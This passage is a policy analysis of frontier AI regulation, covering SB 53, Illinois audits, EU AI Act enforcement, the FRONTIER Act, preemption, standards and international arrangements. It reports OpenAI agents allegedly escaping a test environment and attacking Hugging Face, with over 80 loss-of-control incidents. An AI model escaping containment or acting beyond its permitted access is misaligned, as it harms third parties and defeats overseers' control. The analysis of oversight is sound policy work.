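This rule covers some conduct that an audit might miss. A company could comply fully with a vague framework and still break the law by falsely telling customers that independent experts test all its models. The rule also gives auditors and employees a reason to compare public statements with internal records.

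The ban could also apply to a developer's account of its own revisions. If a company removed a numerical threshold and told readers it had made the threshold more precise, an attorney general could argue that it had misled them about how it manages risk. The developer would probably reply that it honestly thought the new wording was clearer. Emails from the people who drafted the change could show whether it did, so developers should have to keep those emails along with the old versions of the framework.

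### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Its investigations can go further than an Illinois audit. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and, if those are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

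The Commission can therefore discover that a model is dangerous even if the developer has kept every promise in its framework. It also chooses and pays its own experts, which avoids the main conflict of interest in Illinois. But the Act does not require it to examine each developer every year, so a model may go unexamined if officials are busy or have no reason to be suspicious.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the main duties, refusing access, supplying incorrect or misleading information, or failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps protect developers from mistaken fines, but a fine is likely to come long after the conduct that caused it.

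### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, though it assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

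Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is not the same as 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still raise a breach of SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice. That law also covers unfair and fraudulent practices, so the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke its framework. This helps the state considerably, because SB 53 has no penalty for running a dangerous test and probably did not require OpenAI to report this attack.

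If Bonta relied on SB 53, OpenAI's assurances about its testing would be a natural place to start. He would have to show that the assurances were materially misleading and concerned either catastrophic risk or OpenAI's compliance with its framework. OpenAI could argue that it believed them at the time and had reasonable grounds for doing so.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also points to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. The shared problem may help OpenAI argue that its testing met the industry's usual standards, but it would be a poor answer to the claim that the company misled the public. No court had ruled on either argument when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

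The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office issued a subpoena before it sued, and that the office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. An audit report already on file would have given the state a better starting point than questions to the company it suspected.

Other states have also used their general powers. Alabama issued a subpoena over the attack in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from OpenAI. State officials may therefore still apply older laws on deception and consumer protection to a developer that complies with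 SB 53.

### The size of the penalties

The table shows the maximum penalties for a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, and how long the developer would take to earn each amount in revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Amount | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 26 minutes |
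| Illinois SB 315, later violations | $3 million each | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $600 million | 11 days |

A developer would have to commit 600 violations in California to face the same maximum fine as in the EU. Neither state law explains how to count violations. Releasing a model without the tests a company promised in its framework could count as one violation, one for each missing test, or one for each day the model stays on the market. At $1 million a day, a year-long breach could bring a fine of $365 million. A legislature that wants daily penalties should say so explicitly, because courts may otherwise hesitate to multiply a fine.

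The same question arises in the case against OpenAI. IBTimes UK reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, or $5 billion if each of a million misled users did.

The maximum fine also deters a developer less if it expects to avoid paying. The company in the earlier example, which gained $500 million by releasing a model early, would still expect to profit if it thought the chance of paying a $600 million fine was below 83%. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so many fines will be well below the maximum.

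A fine based on a percentage of turnover grows with the company, but it has less effect on a start-up with a dangerous model and few sales. For such a start-up, the EU's alternative limit of €15 million may be the only serious deterrent.

### What deters besides fines

A court order can be far more costly than a penalty under the state laws. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from the conduct he alleges, according to the Associated Press. Taking away profits suits the problem better than a fixed fine because the penalty rises with the gain. In the early-release example, the company would lose the whole $500 million. But it is hard to prove how much of a developer's profit came from skipping a safety step. An order to stop a type of test until an outside expert has approved the containment would be easier to apply.

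Executives may also worry more about personal consequences than about a fine their company can easily pay. American securities law requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the audit report, but no executive has to certify that the company followed its framework. Requiring an executive's certification would cost almost nothing and give a chief executive a strong reason to ask awkward questions before a release.

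Published audits can influence customers, insurers and investors if enough detail remains after redaction. A bank might refuse to give a developer's AI agents access to its systems if the auditor found that the developer often skipped its own containment checks. Shareholders of a listed developer could also sue if it had told them its safety controls worked when its managers knew otherwise.

The Illinois act does not let victims sue a developer simply for violating it, but it leaves other legal claims in place. A business harmed by an AI agent could still sue for negligence, and a published finding that the developer had broken its own rules might help prove the case. That possibility would also make developers more eager to keep findings mild.

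Heavy enforcement can also discourage the kind of disclosure that Bonta's figure of 80 incidents came from. A statute could require courts to lower the penalty when a developer reported a problem promptly and completely, and to raise it sharply when managers knowingly hid the problem.

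## Reconciling state, national and international rules

From 1 January 2027, a large developer that offers the same model in the United States and Europe will have to meet the requirements of California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission at the same time. OpenAI covers California and the EU with one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, while Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53.

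### What one document can cover

| Task | What a developer can share between regimes | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Describing risks, thresholds, safeguards and governance | Most of the text, if the developer starts from the EU's longer list of risks | The AI Office receives a fuller version than the public |
| Reporting on a new model | The same tests and risk assessment | The states require a published summary; the AI Office also wants detailed results and samples |
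| Reporting incidents | One internal procedure, built around the shortest deadline and the broadest definition | Forms and recipients |
| Revising the framework | One list of changes | The AI Office receives updates within five business days; California allows 30 days to publish a justification |
| Outside checks | Records and staff interviews | Illinois requires an audit of compliance; the Code requires tests of the model |
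| Registration | Company details | New York and Illinois each require a disclosure statement |

A shared document can also make a promise written for one law enforceable under another. Suppose a developer promises 20 business days of testing to satisfy the EU Code, repeats the promise in the document it has named as its SB 53 framework, and then tests a model for 15. The AI Office might accept 15 days as enough for that model, but California could still seek a penalty because the developer did not follow its own framework. Lawyers will therefore be tempted to move the EU promises into a separate annex, which will make it harder for readers to tell which promises apply under which law. An index listing each commitment and the laws it is meant to satisfy would solve this with little effort.

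Sharing is possible because the rules have much in common. CSIS found four duties in all nine texts it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The texts differ on who has duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. CSIS concludes that lawmakers broadly agree on how to govern a model but not on which models and harms to govern.

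The rules agree less than the four headings suggest. Under "risk mitigation", a signatory to the EU Code has to bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level before release, while California asks a developer to describe its approach. CSIS itself found no agreement on outside evaluation. California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Michigan's bill would require outside evaluation, while the Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

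### A ceiling, a floor or no federal law

Congress can displace, or preempt, state law in more than one way. Suppose a federal law required one audit a year and a state required two. If the federal law set a ceiling, the developer would need only one audit. If it set a floor, the state could still require two, but no state could accept fewer than one. Without a federal law, each state would set its own audit requirement.

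Developers usually run one safety programme for the whole country, so if national rules set only a minimum that states could exceed, the strictest large state would often set national practice. States see this as a way to raise standards, while companies complain that a few state legislatures would be regulating developers nationwide.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority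 to preempt state law. Colorado rewrote the AI law at the centre of the dispute before any court had ruled on it.

### Duties under the FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

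| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
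| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The bill's revenue threshold for a large developer is far below the states' $500 million a year, so it would cover more start-ups that spend heavily but have little revenue. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could only raise the thresholds, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

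The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which no state law provides for. These minimums could stop companies from satisfying the law with a framework that only lists what they "may consider". However, the drafting needs attention. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says frameworks must meet the minimums, but the section of the bill that creates the duty and its penalty never mentions them. A developer could therefore argue that it owes a penalty only for missing the items listed in that section.

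The annual audit requirement closely follows Illinois's but improves on it by requiring a developer that redacts a published report to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Another clause on access to audit reports refers only to redacted ones, so the sponsors should make the two clauses consistent.

The definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the one in the state laws. It includes loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this wording.

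### What the licensed verifiers would judge

An auditor would check whether a developer followed its framework, while a verifier would judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not persuade it to soften a finding before officials saw it.

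Under the bill, mitigation is good enough if it leaves a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. On a natural reading, this allows more danger from more useful models. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass as long as its chance of causing the catastrophe was below 20%, while a model with $10 billion in expected benefits would need a chance below 1%. Few people would accept a nearly one-in-five chance of catastrophe because a model was useful. A fixed limit on risk, with benefits considered only below that limit, would avoid this result.

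A developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to a recommended correction. That section does not expressly require the developer to make the correction, though the Under Secretary's regulations could. The verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Developers would choose their own verifiers, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless the claim is for death or serious injury and the claimant proves wilful misconduct. This may persuade qualified people to take the work, but it removes one reason for them to be careful. A lenient verifier would then mainly risk losing its licence.

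### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this in an emergency. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

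A developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. No court could review the order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a model could be out of use for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right. That delay may be tolerable for a power limited to imminent disasters, but a mistaken order would be expensive. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

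By default, an order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so it would address distillation better than the state laws do.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors may have had the June export-control directive against Anthropic in mind. But if the government gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign citizens, it could argue that the limit did not apply.

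### Which state laws would go

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. A state could argue that its existing duties are not "new", and a court might give the statute's text more weight than a summary from one sponsor's office.

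Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but many of the federal duties would start later. The dates below assume that the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and that officials met every deadline.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States lose the power to enforce the displaced duties; federal emergency powers and reports on new models begin |
| 28 August 2027 | Minimum requirements for frameworks and a federal channel for incident reports are due |
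| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have frameworks, auditors and registration |
| 1 March 2029 | Very large developers must have a verifier, if the first licence came on 1 March 2028 |

A developer might therefore not have to report a loss of control that injured nobody to any agency for up to six months, and for a year no law would require it to follow a framework. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their replacements are ready. The sponsors could do this by ending each state duty on the day the matching federal duty starts.

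The bill would leave some state powers in place. It exempts generally applicable laws, so California could still sue OpenAI under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, though probably not if the claim depended on a violation of SB 53. The three areas don't include whistleblower protections, and the bill contains none of its own, so the state protections would probably stay. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million a day, unless the US attorney general sued first.

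Section 9 would preempt state laws on disclosure, auditing and reporting, but apparently not a law that only required a developer to be able to shut down its model or to meet a stated level of security. It would therefore remove the modest laws that states have passed but could leave room for stricter ones. Courts might still find that a stricter law conflicted with the federal scheme.

### The proposed change to a floor

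On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would turn Section 9 into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the outline would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

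A federal floor should come with a test for which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 48 hours but only when somebody is injured, while the federal law allows 72 hours and also covers incidents without injuries. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might find the federal law more protective because it covers more incidents, and strike down the state's shorter deadline. If it compared them duty by duty, the developer would report injuries within 48 hours and other incidents within 72, which is easy enough to follow. The new text should require the duty-by-duty comparison and specify who makes it.

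### The arguments over preemption

In a July release, Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

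It is also an estimate for state AI laws of every kind, of which the association counted 131 enacted in 2025. Only three states have frontier safety laws. They are nearly alike, and their main duties fall on a few very rich companies. Keith reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. That argument is fair for laws on chatbots or hiring but weak for laws with a $500 million revenue test. His worry about definitions is better founded, because 20 different state definitions of "incident" would create work without making anyone safer.

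State lawmakers answer that they acted because Congress didn't, and that they can correct mistakes sooner. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could have displaced the three frontier laws. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the suspension, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The preemption in H.R. 9925 has no end date.

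Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. H.R. 9925 divides responsibility similarly, although his failed Utah bill, which the White House opposed, covered frontier developers. His position makes sense if states are to act only until Congress does.

Safety groups disagree less over the federal duties than over the preemption of state laws that comes with them. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft would turn the floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.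 Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A federal ceiling on state rules would be reasonable if the federal duties were stronger than the state ones, already in force and easy to update. The duties in H.R. 9925 are stronger as written, but the bill would take a year or more to work fully and depends on an office that does not exist. A federal floor that states can exceed is safer until that office has shown it can carry out its duties.

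### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. H.R. 9925 will expire with the old Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The new majorities make a floor more likely but do not guarantee one. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have. Losing Obernolte would therefore be a serious setback, because he could bring some of those votes.

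More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. Democrats took full control of six more state governments. If Congress stalls again, several of those states could copy the Illinois law in 2027, and companies may then find a federal floor more attractive.

### How a company practice becomes a standard

A federal law, a state law and the EU Code could all refer to the same technical standard, which would reduce the differences between them without any legislature giving way. Suppose companies want to standardise how they measure a model's hacking ability, for instance by counting success within five attempts. The practice would normally pass through these steps:

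1. Companies try it, and an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum publishes a shared description.
2. A national standards body proposes a project to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations.
3. Experts nominated by national bodies write a draft.
4. The national bodies comment and vote, often more than once, before ISO and IEC publish the standard. This commonly takes about three years.
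5. A law or regulator refers to the standard. In the EU, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it, which creates the presumption of conformity.

American laws can refer to standards more loosely. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to describe how it incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry approaches, so the developer could choose among them.

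| Body | Existing work | What frontier regulation still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | ISO 31000 on risk management; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI; ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation | Capability thresholds and tests for frontier models |
| CEN and CENELEC | Standards for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, which the Commission requested in 2023 and which missed their April 2025 deadline | A harmonised standard for the duties in Article 55 |
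| NIST, the US standards agency | A voluntary AI risk framework (2023), a profile for generative AI (2024) and draft guidance on misuse of powerful models | Settled tests that a law could require |
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical reports on its members' practices | A vote for outsiders, and any legal standing |

Existing standards can still improve company frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and standards for product safety and medical devices. The frameworks were better on matters specific to frontier AI, such as capability thresholds, evaluation triggers and external testing. The standards were better at making an organisation explain its approach, because they require it to define risk, justify its limits, link test results to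 severity and likelihood, and check that its safeguards work.

A company framework could set a cyber threshold, such as METR's illustrative 50% success rate on eight-hour challenges, and state the safeguards it triggers. Someone applying ISO 31000 would also have to explain why the threshold was 50% and not 20%, how likely an attack would be at that level, and how much damage it would do.

Ziosi and colleagues also found that the standards make top management ultimately responsible and assign oversight to a separate body. Company frameworks vary in how clearly they do this, and most contain little about giving safety staff enough resources. A legislature could adopt these parts of the standards now, because they don't depend on unsettled science.

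The researchers recommend combining the two approaches. That seems right, but they compared documents and did not test whether companies that follow the standards have fewer accidents. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, whose staff had also graded the companies' frameworks against established risk management, so the two comparisons are not fully independent.

### Speed, influence and missing measurements

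Ziosi and colleagues report that ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. A standard should therefore cover matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and which records to keep, and leave the tests to an annex that a regulator updates every year.

Industry influence is hard to avoid because the people who know how to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Those companies can also afford to send staff to years of meetings, while small charities and poorer countries often cannot. Companies' expert help is useful, but it can leave gaps. CSIS found security measures in every text it compared except Anthropic's proposed transparency law, even though the theft of model weights is among the dangers Anthropic takes most seriously. Publicly funding independent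 experts, and publishing the reasons when their comments are rejected, would help correct such omissions.

A committee also cannot standardise a measurement before someone has worked out how to make it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that federal oversight would need evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and recursive self-improvement, and certified assessors, none of which exist yet. Developing them would take several years. The institute mainly fears that Congress will preempt state laws quickly and leave federal oversight for later.

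The FRONTIER Act deals with this by asking each would-be verifier to propose its own benchmarks and methods. Verifiers could then try different approaches, and officials could compare the results. But two verifiers might reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and a developer could hire the one whose method suited its model. The Under Secretary could discourage this by having every verifier assess the same model each year and publishing how far their results differed.

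### China's rules and company frameworks

Unlike the American states, China already requires a government check before many public releases. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company offering a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not cover an accident like the Hugging Face breach.

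Chinese and American checks have also focused on different harms. China's 2024 technical requirements call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, largely about forbidden or discriminatory content and other unlawful output. A model could pass such a test and still be able to help with a cyberattack. A Chinese national AI safety framework published in 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but only as guidance. An American regulator therefore could not treat Chinese approval as evidence about catastrophic risk, nor could a Chinese official treat an Illinois audit as evidence about content.

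Chinese developers have written less about frontier risks than their American competitors. None of the twelve frameworks METR counted came from a Chinese company, although China's Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments. The closest equivalent is a frontier risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, so capability thresholds are known in China even if few companies there have publicly adopted them.

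Companies from several countries accepted the same basic promise in the Seoul commitments, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept it, and a company that published nothing faced no penalty. CSIS ranks the text among the lightest it compared and suggests that negotiations with the companies before the summit shaped it. Later summits in France and India gave more attention to investment and adoption.

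After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. China's statement called the latter an AI dialogue. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems during a test, Beijing would need to learn quickly that the attack was an accident. Washington could tell Beijing only if it knew about the accident, which depends on domestic reporting rules.

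### Recognition, a shared minimum or a treaty

| Arrangement | Who verifies | A country that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | The developer's home regulator, whose findings other countries accept | Its developers must satisfy each foreign market separately |
| Shared minimum | Each country's own regulator, perhaps with reviews by other members | Its developers must meet the minimum to sell in member countries, but not at home |
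| Treaty | An international body, or inspectors from other members | It has no duties, unless members restrict its trade or its supply of chips |

Mutual recognition would save developers the most work. The United States and the EU already accept many of each other's inspections of medicine factories, for example. But each side first examined the other's inspectors, and the United States has no AI regulator for the Commission to examine. An Illinois audit would be a poor substitute, because the auditor does not judge whether the risks are acceptable.

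Governments could start by recognising the same evidence without having to accept each other's verdicts. If an evaluator tested a model by an agreed method, the AI Office, a federal verifier and an Illinois auditor could each draw their own conclusions from the results, and the developer would pay for only one set of tests.

A shared minimum would require more from governments. They would have to agree on a few duties, such as testing for weapons and cyber capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting loss of control, and each would enforce them at home. Some countries would be tempted to enforce them loosely to attract developers. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, addresses a similar problem by having members review one another and publishing a list of countries with weak controls. Banks then scrutinize business from those countries more closely.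 With a similar list for AI, cloud providers and chip sellers could do the same for developers from listed countries.

Neither arrangement would do much to constrain a developer that stayed in its own country and published its model's weights. Only a treaty that its government had joined would bind it.

A treaty would also be the hardest to verify. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but would find it harder to tell a prohibited training run from ordinary work on the same machines. Countries would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect models that their armed forces use. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, because uranium is harder to move unnoticed than model weights are to copy. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and obtained weapons, and North Korea withdrew from it.

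Members of an AI treaty could put pressure on outsiders by refusing to sell them advanced chips. That would work best against countries that cannot make their own, and less well against China, whose participation would matter more than that of any country except the United States. The two countries could make a more limited agreement in which each promised to tell the other when its agents entered the other's systems. This agreement would need no inspectors, because the victim could often discover a broken promise itself.
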